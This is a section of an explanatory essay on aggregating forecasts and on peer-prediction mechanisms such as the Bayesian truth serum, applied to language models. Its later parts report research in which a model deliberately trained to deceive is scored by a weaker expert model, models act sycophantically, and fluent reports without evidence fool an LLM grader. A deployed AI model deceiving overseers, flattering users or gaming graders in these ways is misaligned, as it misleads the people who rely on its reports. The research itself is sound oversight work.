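In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) compared several methods on data from twelve experiments, including Palley and Soll's. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, people predicted the number of heads in 100 flips. Minimal pivoting cut the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, from 7.5 heads to 5.3 when everyone had private evidence, and from 12.8 to 10.7 when only some people did. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips, the error fell from 9.3 to 8.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

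Rilling proposes doubling the correction, which would raise the 60% average to 70%. In his model, twice the gap is the largest fixed multiple that never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average. Doubling beat the simple average in all twelve data sets and beat minimal pivoting in ten.

People didn't follow the model exactly. Palley and Soll found that people's own estimates and their predictions of others' estimates both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people assume coins are fair. Pivoting therefore helped most with nearly fair coins, whereas extremizing helps most with heavily biased ones.

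### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a related rule for choosing between answers, in which people vote and predict how others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted is selected. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, presumably because it is large and famous. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts a high "yes" vote, but fewer people vote "yes" than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and is selected.

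Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They showed this by comparing the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The table gives the results for an idealised crowd.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
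| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two crowds give the same votes with the same confidence, but they began with different shared knowledge, which shows up in their predictions of the vote. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would vote yes, so a two-thirds majority is what people would expect if it were not the capital. If Columbia were not the capital, only 17% would vote yes, so the same majority is what people would expect if it were.

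In experiments with 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art questions illustrate double-counted evidence. Everyone knows that few works sell for over $30,000, and a majority vote counts this fact once for each voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

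The rule has been less useful for future events, where even the best-informed person may not know the answer. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 216 American football games and 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. Among all participants, it predicted 51.4% of the games correctly, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among those who did best on a football quiz, it got 60.2%, compared with 59.0%. For the elections, it got 80.0% with all participants, compared with 79.1% for a majority vote, and 82.7% with the better-informed participants, compared with 79.6%. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight did better than all of these, predicting 86.4% of the races correctly.

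### Can language models predict one another's answers?

Using these methods with language models requires models that can predict other models' answers, and those answers must rest partly on evidence that the predicting model lacks. The evidence that the first requirement can be met is stronger than the evidence for the second.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, what percentage of language models would answer yes to various questions. The models' predictions correlated strongly with the actual votes, while their stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether they were right. So even these models, which are well behind the best of late 2026, could usefully predict what other models would say. Predicting another model's exact probability is harder, and the experiments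 didn't test it.

The good predictions did not reliably improve the answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues first sampled each model 25 times per question and treated the samples as a crowd. On two sets of questions, the surprisingly popular rule did between 2.3 percentage points worse and 5.2 points better than a majority vote, which is well within the margin of error. But this was a poor test, because the models predicted how language models in general would vote, while the actual votes came from repeated runs of a single model.

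Asking a model to predict its own repeated answers would add little, even if it predicted them perfectly. Repeated runs on one prompt share all their evidence, so the ideal prediction of the average answer is the average itself, and pivoting leaves the forecast unchanged. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

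They also pooled all five models. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they report that choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This may not reveal much about the rule, because the individual models averaged only 10–28% on these questions, so reversing their answers would also have scored well. In an appendix, however, they report that the rule brought large gains on the same set.

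None of the methods tested did better than chance on 100 questions about events after the models' training. The prompts contained only the questions, with no news articles, so the models had little shared or private evidence. A fairer test would give the models different articles and tell each model which ones the others had read.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and several related methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but their calibration errors were 21–32% lower. Liu attributes the better calibration to reduced overconfidence, and suggests using these methods to estimate uncertainty but not to choose the answer.

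*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a majority vote. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. The reliable models say A, and the guessers both happen to say B. Agreement between the reliable models is easy to predict, so the rule discounts it and selects B. Predictable agreement can come from accuracy as well as from shared evidence. Ai and colleagues proved that when models are at least as good as chance and make independent mistakes, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does.

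Their alternative reverses the correction. With four strong models, it raised accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 89.3% to 90.0%. They count how often each model's answers have coincided with each other model's answers across many questions, instead of asking the models for predictions. This doesn't require knowing any of the outcomes. But the counts show how much the models typically agree, whereas an aggregator needs to know how much evidence they share on the particular question.

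## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Every payment described so far ultimately depends on an outcome, but some questions never produce one that anybody can check. Nobody will learn whether a metro line would have opened on time under a different contractor, and no record shows whether a restaurant is good. *Peer prediction* replaces the missing outcome with another person's report, so the asker scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's.

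Simply paying people to agree with each other doesn't ensure that they report honestly. A diner who has a bad meal at a popular restaurant still expects the next diner to enjoy theirs, so she earns more by saying she liked hers.

### Turning a report into a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying each person for the accuracy of a prediction that the asker makes from her report. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has an 85% chance of a good experience if the quality is high and a 45% chance if it is low. Each buyer tells the asker "good" or "bad", and the asker then does three things:

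1. She uses Bayes' rule to work out what the report implies about the product. After "bad", the chance of high quality falls from 50% to 21%.
2. She turns this into a prediction of another buyer's report. After "bad", the chance that the other buyer says "good" is 0.21 × 85% + 0.79 × 45%, or 54%. After "good", it is 71%.
3. She pays the first buyer the logarithmic score of that prediction when the other report arrives.

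A buyer who had a bad experience gives the other buyer a 54% chance of saying "good". If she reports "bad", the asker predicts the same 54%, and her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she reports "good", the asker predicts 71%, and her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. So she does better by being honest, even though the other buyer is more likely to say "good". This assumes that the other buyer is honest too, so everyone being honest is an equilibrium.

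The asker can add a constant to make the scores positive, or multiply them to make effort worthwhile, though the multiplier may have to be large. Someone who never tries the product does best by saying "good" and has an expected score of −0.656, while someone who tries it and reports honestly has an expected score of −0.632. The gain is only 0.024 points, so if someone would need a dollar to make trying the product worthwhile, each point has to be worth over $40.

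### Why the priors have to match

To work out the 54% and 71%, the asker has to know the prior and how often each kind of product pleases people. The buyer also has to agree with those figures. Suppose she privately started with an 80% chance of high quality. After a bad experience, she lowers it to 52% and gives the other buyer a 66% chance of saying "good". The asker's prediction after "good" (71%) is closer to her own belief than the one after "bad" (54%), so she expects a higher score from lying (−0.65) than from honesty (−0.67).

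Miller and colleagues suggest that buyers with unusual beliefs also report those beliefs, ideally before they try the product. The asker can then make the prediction that each buyer would make herself. Miller and colleagues expect this to be unnecessary for products with a long history of ratings, because most buyers will trust the asker's estimates, but a one-off forecasting question has no such history.

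### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need for the asker to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score in a convenient form. Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share. A person who answered k and predicted the shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

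ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

The first term, the *information score*, is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is a positive weight α times her *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose 60% of people answer yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 50% for each answer. Everyone who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. With α = 1, a person who predicted 50% for each answer also gets a prediction score of 0.6 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.02. The information scores average 0.02, so if everyone made that prediction, the two kinds of score would cancel when added across everyone. The total is always zero when α = 1.

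People in the minority can score higher than those in the majority. If 30% say no when people predicted 20%, those who say no score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, while those who say yes score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison of actual and predicted shares to choose an answer.

An honest person should expect others to underestimate how common her answer is, because her own opinion is evidence that other people share it. People with a different opinion lack that evidence and predict a lower share. Their predictions pull down the average, so she expects the true share to be above it.

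The product example shows this in numbers. Buyers with a bad experience predict that 46% of buyers will say "bad", and buyers with a good experience predict 29%. If the quality is low, 55% will say "bad", while the geometric-mean prediction will be only 37%. In a very large crowd of honest buyers, the information scores are:

| Answer | If quality is high | If quality is low | Expected after a bad experience |
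|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.22 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| "Bad" | −0.73 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

A buyer who had a bad experience thinks there is a 79% chance that quality is low, so she expects to do better by saying "bad". The buyers need to know the 85% and 45% figures to make their predictions, but the asker doesn't.

Prelec's proof requires infinitely many people with a common prior, whose opinions are independent once the true share of people holding each opinion is known (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016, *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*). Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher average information score.

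### The same answer for different reasons

Prelec's model also requires people with the same answer to have the same beliefs about everyone else, but they may not if their reasons for the answer differ. Suppose one buyer knows that her experience was bad because a courier dropped her parcel. She has learned nothing about the product's quality, so she still considers high and low quality equally likely. Her expected score, averaged across the table, is about −0.17 for "bad" and −0.04 for "good", so she does better by lying.

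Buyers who can't tell why a product failed still have an incentive to be honest, but a smaller one. Suppose luck matters so much that the chance of a good experience is 70% with a high-quality product and 60% with a low-quality one. For a buyer who has a bad experience, the advantage of honesty falls from 0.34 points to 0.02, because her experience is now only weak evidence of what other buyers experienced.

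Two models might both give the metro line a 60% chance, one because of the operator's announcement and the other because of a supplier's statement. They might then expect different answers from other models. The serum's guarantee of honest probabilities is therefore least secure when models have different evidence, which is also when an aggregator would gain most from seeing that evidence.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines a broader form of this problem, in which people know more than the permitted answers can express. In its example, graders pass or fail essays and earn a reward for agreeing. Each grader's impression combines the essay's quality with a personal error, on a scale where the average is 0. The teacher sets the pass mark at 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay, but she thinks another grader has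 only a 48% chance of passing it, so she fails it. As other graders near the mark do the same, the effective pass mark rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, until they fail every essay.

Three more elaborate mechanisms, including a version of the truth serum, avoided this collapse in the same setting. But under all three, the pass mark drifted to the average, so half the essays passed regardless of the mark the teacher had announced. Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting finer answers, such as low, medium and high, and converting them to pass or fail afterwards. This gives the teacher more choice over the pass mark.

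### Small groups and several questions

Jens Witkowski and David Parkes (2012) adapted the serum to yes-or-no questions in small groups. For example, buyers might each rate a product "good" or "bad" and predict the chance that another buyer will say "good". To score the first buyer's rating, the asker takes a second buyer's prediction, raises it if the first buyer said "good" or lowers it if she said "bad", and scores the result against a third buyer's rating. The first buyer also earns a proper score for her own prediction.

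This works because the first buyer has evidence that the second buyer lacked. Suppose the second buyer predicted a 71% chance of "good". A first buyer with a bad experience would lower that to 59%. If the asker moves the prediction by ten points to match her answer, saying "bad" produces 61%, close to the 59% she believes, and saying "good" produces 81%. But honesty is no longer the equilibrium that pays the most, because everyone could earn close to the maximum by saying "good" and predicting that 100% will say it.

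Other repairs use several similar questions and don't require predictions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) proposed giving a person 1 point if her answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and subtracting 1 point if it matches the peer's answer to a different question. Two honest buyers agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and match on different products 54.5% of the time, so each scores 0.08 points on average. If everyone always says "good", their answers match on both the same product and different products, so everyone scores 0.

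The *peer truth serum*, which Goel (2023) describes in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, rewards an answer only if it matches a peer's, and gives larger rewards for rarer answers. The reward for a match is 1 divided by how often that answer occurs on similar questions. After a bad experience, a buyer expects a reward of 0.46/0.35 = 1.33 for reporting "bad" and 0.54/0.65 = 0.82 for reporting "good".

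### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that many of these mechanisms work by paying for *mutual information*, which measures how much one person's report helps the asker predict another's. It is zero if the reports are independent.

A person can only produce a false report by altering what she knows, for instance by changing some answers, adding random errors or ignoring the question. Unless she has another source of information about her peer's report, none of these changes can make her own report more informative about it, a principle statisticians call the *data processing inequality*. So if the payment equals, on average, the mutual information between the two reports, she can't gain by lying.

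By the same reasoning, a buyer who tries only half the products and guesses about the rest expects 0.04 points per product instead of 0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In the Bayesian truth serum, an honest person's expected information score is the mutual information between her answer and the whole crowd's answers, given what one randomly chosen peer knows. In the product example, this is also about 0.08, by coincidence.

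To pay for mutual information directly, the asker has to estimate how people's answers are related. Kong and Schoenebeck do this by counting how often each pair of answers occurs across many similar questions. With infinitely many questions, honesty maximises a person's expected payment whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) then gave a method that needs only a fixed number of questions. In its simplest form, two people answer the same four yes-or-no questions, which the asker splits into two pairs. If each person says yes to exactly one question in a pair, the pair scores 1 when they said yes to the same question and −1 when they said yes to different ones. Otherwise it scores 0. Each person's payment is the product of the two scores, so someone who always says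 yes gets 0.

Someone who reverses every answer gets the same payment as before, because both values change sign. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that if the asker knows nothing about the prior, no mechanism can pay honest people strictly more than people who consistently swap the labels. This seems a minor problem in practice, since "good" and "bad" already have meanings and people would have to coordinate to reverse them.

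### How people can still cheat

*Uninformative equilibria*, in which reports contain no evidence, are a more serious problem. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, if every buyer says "good" without trying the product, the asker always predicts a 71% chance of "good", and the answer is always "good". Each buyer earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest buyers. A buyer who alone said "bad" would earn ln 0.54 = −0.62, so nobody gains by deviating. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction removes the advantage of this strategy, as does the truth serum, where an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts earns ln 1 = 0.

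A smaller group can also collude. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which 40 of 100 people plan to misreport together. Before seeing their private signals, all 40 expect the plan to raise their payments, but after seeing them, some may no longer expect to gain. The collusion may therefore fail if the group can't hold its members to the plan.

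Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare with each other. They also fund each person's payment from another person's, so that the group can't profit at the asker's expense. Finally, the asker can pay an outside expert to examine suspicious patterns.

These defences don't stop people from all relying on the same easily observed cue. Suppose half of all products come in blue packaging, and buyers say "good" whenever the packaging is blue. They always agree about the same product and agree half the time about different ones, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 0.5 points per product. Honest buyers who take the effort to assess each product earn 0.08. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help because the packaging varies from product to product.

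*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on peer grading that found an equilibrium in which all the graders used a low-effort shortcut, and no other equilibrium would have made one grader better off without making another worse off. The paper also describes Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 reply, which is to collect the cue as well as the judgement and pay only for what the judgement adds to the cue. Reports based on packaging would then earn nothing, but the asker has to think of each cue in advance.

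Shared evidence has the same effect as a shared cue. Two forecasters who read the same article will usually agree more closely than two who read independent articles, so they earn more, even though the second reading gives an aggregator no new evidence. Mutual information between reports rises as their evidence overlaps, so a payment based on it can reward forecasters for all consulting the same popular source.

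Most of the guarantees also assume that people care only about their average score. Suppose a buyer gets a bonus if her score under Miller and colleagues' rule is above −0.5. After a bad experience, an honest report scores either −0.62 or −0.77, so it never earns the bonus. If she says "good" instead, she has a 54% chance of scoring −0.34, which does. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) found that no existing mechanism naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They designed a mechanism for yes-or-no signals in which honesty gives at least as good a chance as lying of exceeding any given score. Miller and colleagues propose letting the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a higher average score always means a better chance of winning.

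### Experiments on people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Groups of people played a repeated game in real time, and the researchers inferred their strategies from their reports. With peer prediction, players coordinated on uninformative equilibria. Without it, most players were consistently honest, so the payments made the reports worse.

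The truth serum has done better in surveys. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. People paid by their serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. Those who received the payments without an explanation also made fewer false claims as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the scores.

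*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports a survey of over 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct. The researchers told one group that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by the serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group. The figures for stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared were 22.5% and 15.6%. Nobody knows the true rates, so these differences show greater honesty only if people rarely confess to things they haven't done. The respondents may also have reacted to being told that honesty would increase the donation, and not to the scoring rule itself.

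The surveys and the game differed in whether people could learn to coordinate. Someone who fills in one survey alone has little chance to discover that giving the same uninformative answer as everyone else is rewarded, but players in a repeated game can discover this within a few rounds. Reinforcement learning is more like the repeated game than the survey, because a model produces many answers and training reinforces those that earned the most reward.

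### What the payments elicit

At best, these mechanisms elicit an honest answer to the question asked. If the asker requests only a probability, a model loses nothing by attaching an invented list of documents, as with scoring rules. *Collective Revelation* describes a mechanism that also adjusts for how well informed each expert is, still without a known outcome. This would help an aggregator weight the experts, but it wouldn't tell her which evidence they share.

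To elicit evidence with these methods, the asker has to score answers about the evidence itself. She could ask each model which document changed its forecast most: the operator's announcement, the inspector's report or the newspaper story. She would then score each model's choice against the others' choices. The theory applies if a model's honest choice helps predict what the others will choose, which is plausible when they have read some of the same material. The method works poorly for a document that only one model has read. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, naming that document earns nothing because no other model can match the answer, so the model might do better by naming a popular one.

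Miller and colleagues give similar advice about reviewers who know more than their ratings show. An economist on a mixed panel may know how computer scientists will react to a proposal and adjust her own rating to match. Miller and colleagues recommend asking her separately for her view of the proposal from the perspective of each discipline, so that her report can include this knowledge.

However, the asker can't list every possible piece of evidence in advance, and the mechanisms in this section need a short list of answers or a simple number. They depend on how often each answer occurs or on predictions of those counts. Two forecasters who describe the same evidence in their own words will almost never write the same sentence, so nearly every answer would occur only once.

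## Peer prediction applied to what language models write

A language model can compare reports that share no wording, because it can estimate how probable one text is given another. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used this ability to extend peer prediction from ratings and multiple-choice answers to free text, the form most accounts of evidence take.

### Scoring a text by how well it predicts another

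Under Miller and colleagues' rule, the asker has to know the prior to predict one buyer's rating from another's. Lu and colleagues have a language model make the prediction instead, since it has learned from its training which statements tend to go together. If i and j review the same paper, reviewer i's score is

log Pr(review j | review i).

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assign a probability to every possible next token. To score i's review, the asker puts it in the prompt and looks up the probability of each token in j's review. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of j's whole review given i's.

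In the metro example, suppose a second model reports that test trains are running and that the signals have faults. The scoring model gives the statement about test trains a 10% chance before reading the first model's report and 40% afterwards, so the first model gains ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 points. If the probability of the statement about faults rises from 5% to 30%, the first model gains another ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.79 points.

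Lu and colleagues proved that if the scoring model's predictions are close enough to the correct ones, honest and careful reviewing is approximately an equilibrium. A reviewer can gain at most ε by lying or saving effort if the other reviewer is honest and careful, where ε is the most that the scoring model's errors can lower the average log score. Such accuracy is hard to achieve for long texts. A scoring model that loses only 0.01 points per token is off by 3 points on a 300-token report, which is more than the 1.79 points that depend on mentioning the faults.

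Two reviews can also predict each other because their authors write in the same style. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite both reviews in a standard format before scoring them. When the scoring model's token probabilities aren't available, they split j's review into separate judgments and ask the model to rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly i's review contradicts or supports each one. The sum of these ratings is a rough substitute for the log probability.

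They tested the method on reviews of 300 machine learning papers and 1,000 restaurants. Average scores fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced the whole review with a review of something else. For the papers, scores also fell when they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-4, and fell further with one written by the weaker GPT-3.5.

### Paying only for what the asker doesn't have

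A reviewer who merely summarises a paper's abstract still makes other reviews easier to predict, because they discuss the same topic. To remove this reward, Lu and colleagues add a synopsis to the scoring model's prompt, so that the score becomes

log Pr(review j | review i, synopsis).

If the abstract is used as the synopsis, a review that only repeats the abstract should score no higher than a blank one. In theory, a careful review still has an advantage over a superficial one. In the experiments, adding the synopsis also increased the penalty for reviews written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

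This suits evidence reports because an aggregator can put everything she already has in the synopsis. If she includes the operator's announcement, the scoring model might give the statement about test trains a 40% chance whether or not it reads the first model's report. That report then earns nothing for repeating the announcement but still earns 1.79 points for mentioning the signal faults. She can add reports to the synopsis as they arrive, as long as she holds back at least one for the scoring model to predict.

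Evidence unrelated to anything in the other reports still earns nothing, as with multiple-choice answers, but the reports don't have to match as closely. For example, if one model read the inspector's report and another read a local story about night-time repairs, a good scoring model can detect the connection.

### Tests against padding and rephrasing

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this payment into a measure of how informative a text is, called GEM. For a candidate text x and a reference text y, which doesn't have to be of high quality, the score is

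log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y).

Whoever writes x can't affect the subtracted term, so the incentives don't change. The average score now estimates the mutual information between the two writers' texts. A version called GEM-S includes a synopsis in both terms.

The obvious alternative is to ask a strong language model to grade each text. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, GPT-4o's grades had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. But the GPT-4o grader was easier to fool. Xu and colleagues altered reviews of 300 papers and measured how the average score changed, in standard deviations:

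| Change to the review | GPT-4o grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
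| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The abstract-only reviews most resemble a fluent report with no evidence behind it. The GPT-4o grader rated them above reviews by people who had the whole paper, while GEM-S penalised them more than any other change. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer graders may be less likely to make this mistake.

The choice of synopsis can reverse a ranking. When Xu and colleagues scored language models as reviewers, several large models beat the human reviewers on both GEM and GEM-S. But when they added the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors to the synopsis, the human reviewers scored highest. An aggregator who leaves something she already knows out of the synopsis will therefore reward reviewers for repeating it.

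### Training a model with a much smaller scorer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used almost the same score to evaluate and train language models that are stronger than the model supervising them. Each round has three roles:

- The **source** writes the answer that earns the score.
- The **target** writes another answer to the same question.
- The **expert**, a separate and possibly much weaker model, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer.

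The source earns log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer). The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as the source. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how their answers usually compare. The expert can earn a logarithmic score for its own predictions.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment. The proof uses the data processing inequality, as Kong and Schoenebeck's does.

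The other theorem allows different priors, provided that everyone's prior comes from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with a gain from lying of at most ε, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ).

Here, I limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, L limits how far two priors can differ in the log probability of an answer, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four options, with I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 standard keyboard characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups might also work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

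The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as participants and SmolLM, with 0.135 billion parameters, as the expert. One participant had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from a language model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

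They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so an honest source helps it more than a deceptive one.

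However, a large expert was a poor choice. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute values.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
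|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones. A developer with a trustworthy model of that size would do better to have it judge answers directly. The size gap doesn't fully explain the results. When an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model competed, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

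The formula gives a reason to be cautious about such contests. For two answers a and b, the score equals log[Pr(a and b)/(Pr(a) × Pr(b))], which is the same whichever answer is the source. An expert with perfectly consistent probabilities would therefore give both copies the same score. Any difference must come from something else, such as the expert's errors, which may be why better experts didn't give better rankings. This is consistent with the theorems, which compare one participant's score for honesty with the score it would get by lying, but don't guarantee that an honest model will outscore a dishonest one.

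Results also varied by subject. Across subjects within mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The negative correlation is a bad sign for forecasting, where much of the evidence is general knowledge.

### Rewarding surprise within one model's answers

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They gave SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question they sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They treated the 64 responses as the crowd, calculated each one's truth serum score, and used it as the reward in GRPO training. The reward didn't depend on the correct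 answers.

After training, adding the user's opinion changed 4% of the model's answers, down from 23%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. To find out which part of the score was responsible, Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with other rewards. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
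|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correctness, using the true answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Witkowski and Parkes's version | +11.3 | −13 |

Without the prediction score, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Nothing kept its predictions accurate, so an answer could look surprisingly common merely because the model had predicted badly.

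The prediction score worked almost as well alone, which is harder to explain because that score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Responses that give the majority answer may also make better predictions, so that rewarding predictions favours that answer, but this is untested. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers a larger reward, as the truth serum and the peer truth serum both do. The result for the prediction score alone counts against this, because that score gives rarer answers no extra reward.

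The improvement didn't carry over well to other models. On the same test, the share of changed answers rose slightly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It fell by nine points for a Phi-3 model, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of that model to keep. In a test with several rounds of pressure, all five models held their position for longer, three of them significantly. Each result comes from a single training run, and the true-or-false test had only 100 questions. The method used about 80 times as much computation as ordinary training on correct answers.

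When a model reports what the user wants to hear, its answers are a poor guide to its evidence, so less sycophancy would help an aggregator. But the 64 responses all come from one model and one prompt, so they share all their evidence. The reward also ignores the written reasoning, and Mytsyk and colleagues found responses that argued for one answer and then gave the opposite on the last line.

### When models share a mistake

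Peer prediction rewards honest reports of what a model believes, so it can reward a false statement when two models share the same false belief. Suppose both have learned from an outdated page that the metro line still needs a second tunnel. The scoring model puts the chance that the second model's report mentions the tunnel at 2% before reading the first model's report and 50% after. The first model then earns ln 25 ≈ 3.2 points for its false statement, the same as it would earn for a true one with the same probabilities.

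Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give reasons to expect this often. When several models got a question wrong on a standard mathematics test, they all gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for any answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shared habits can therefore make one model's output predict another's even when neither has any evidence. Discussion between models may not help. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models reached confident agreement on false claims through discussion.

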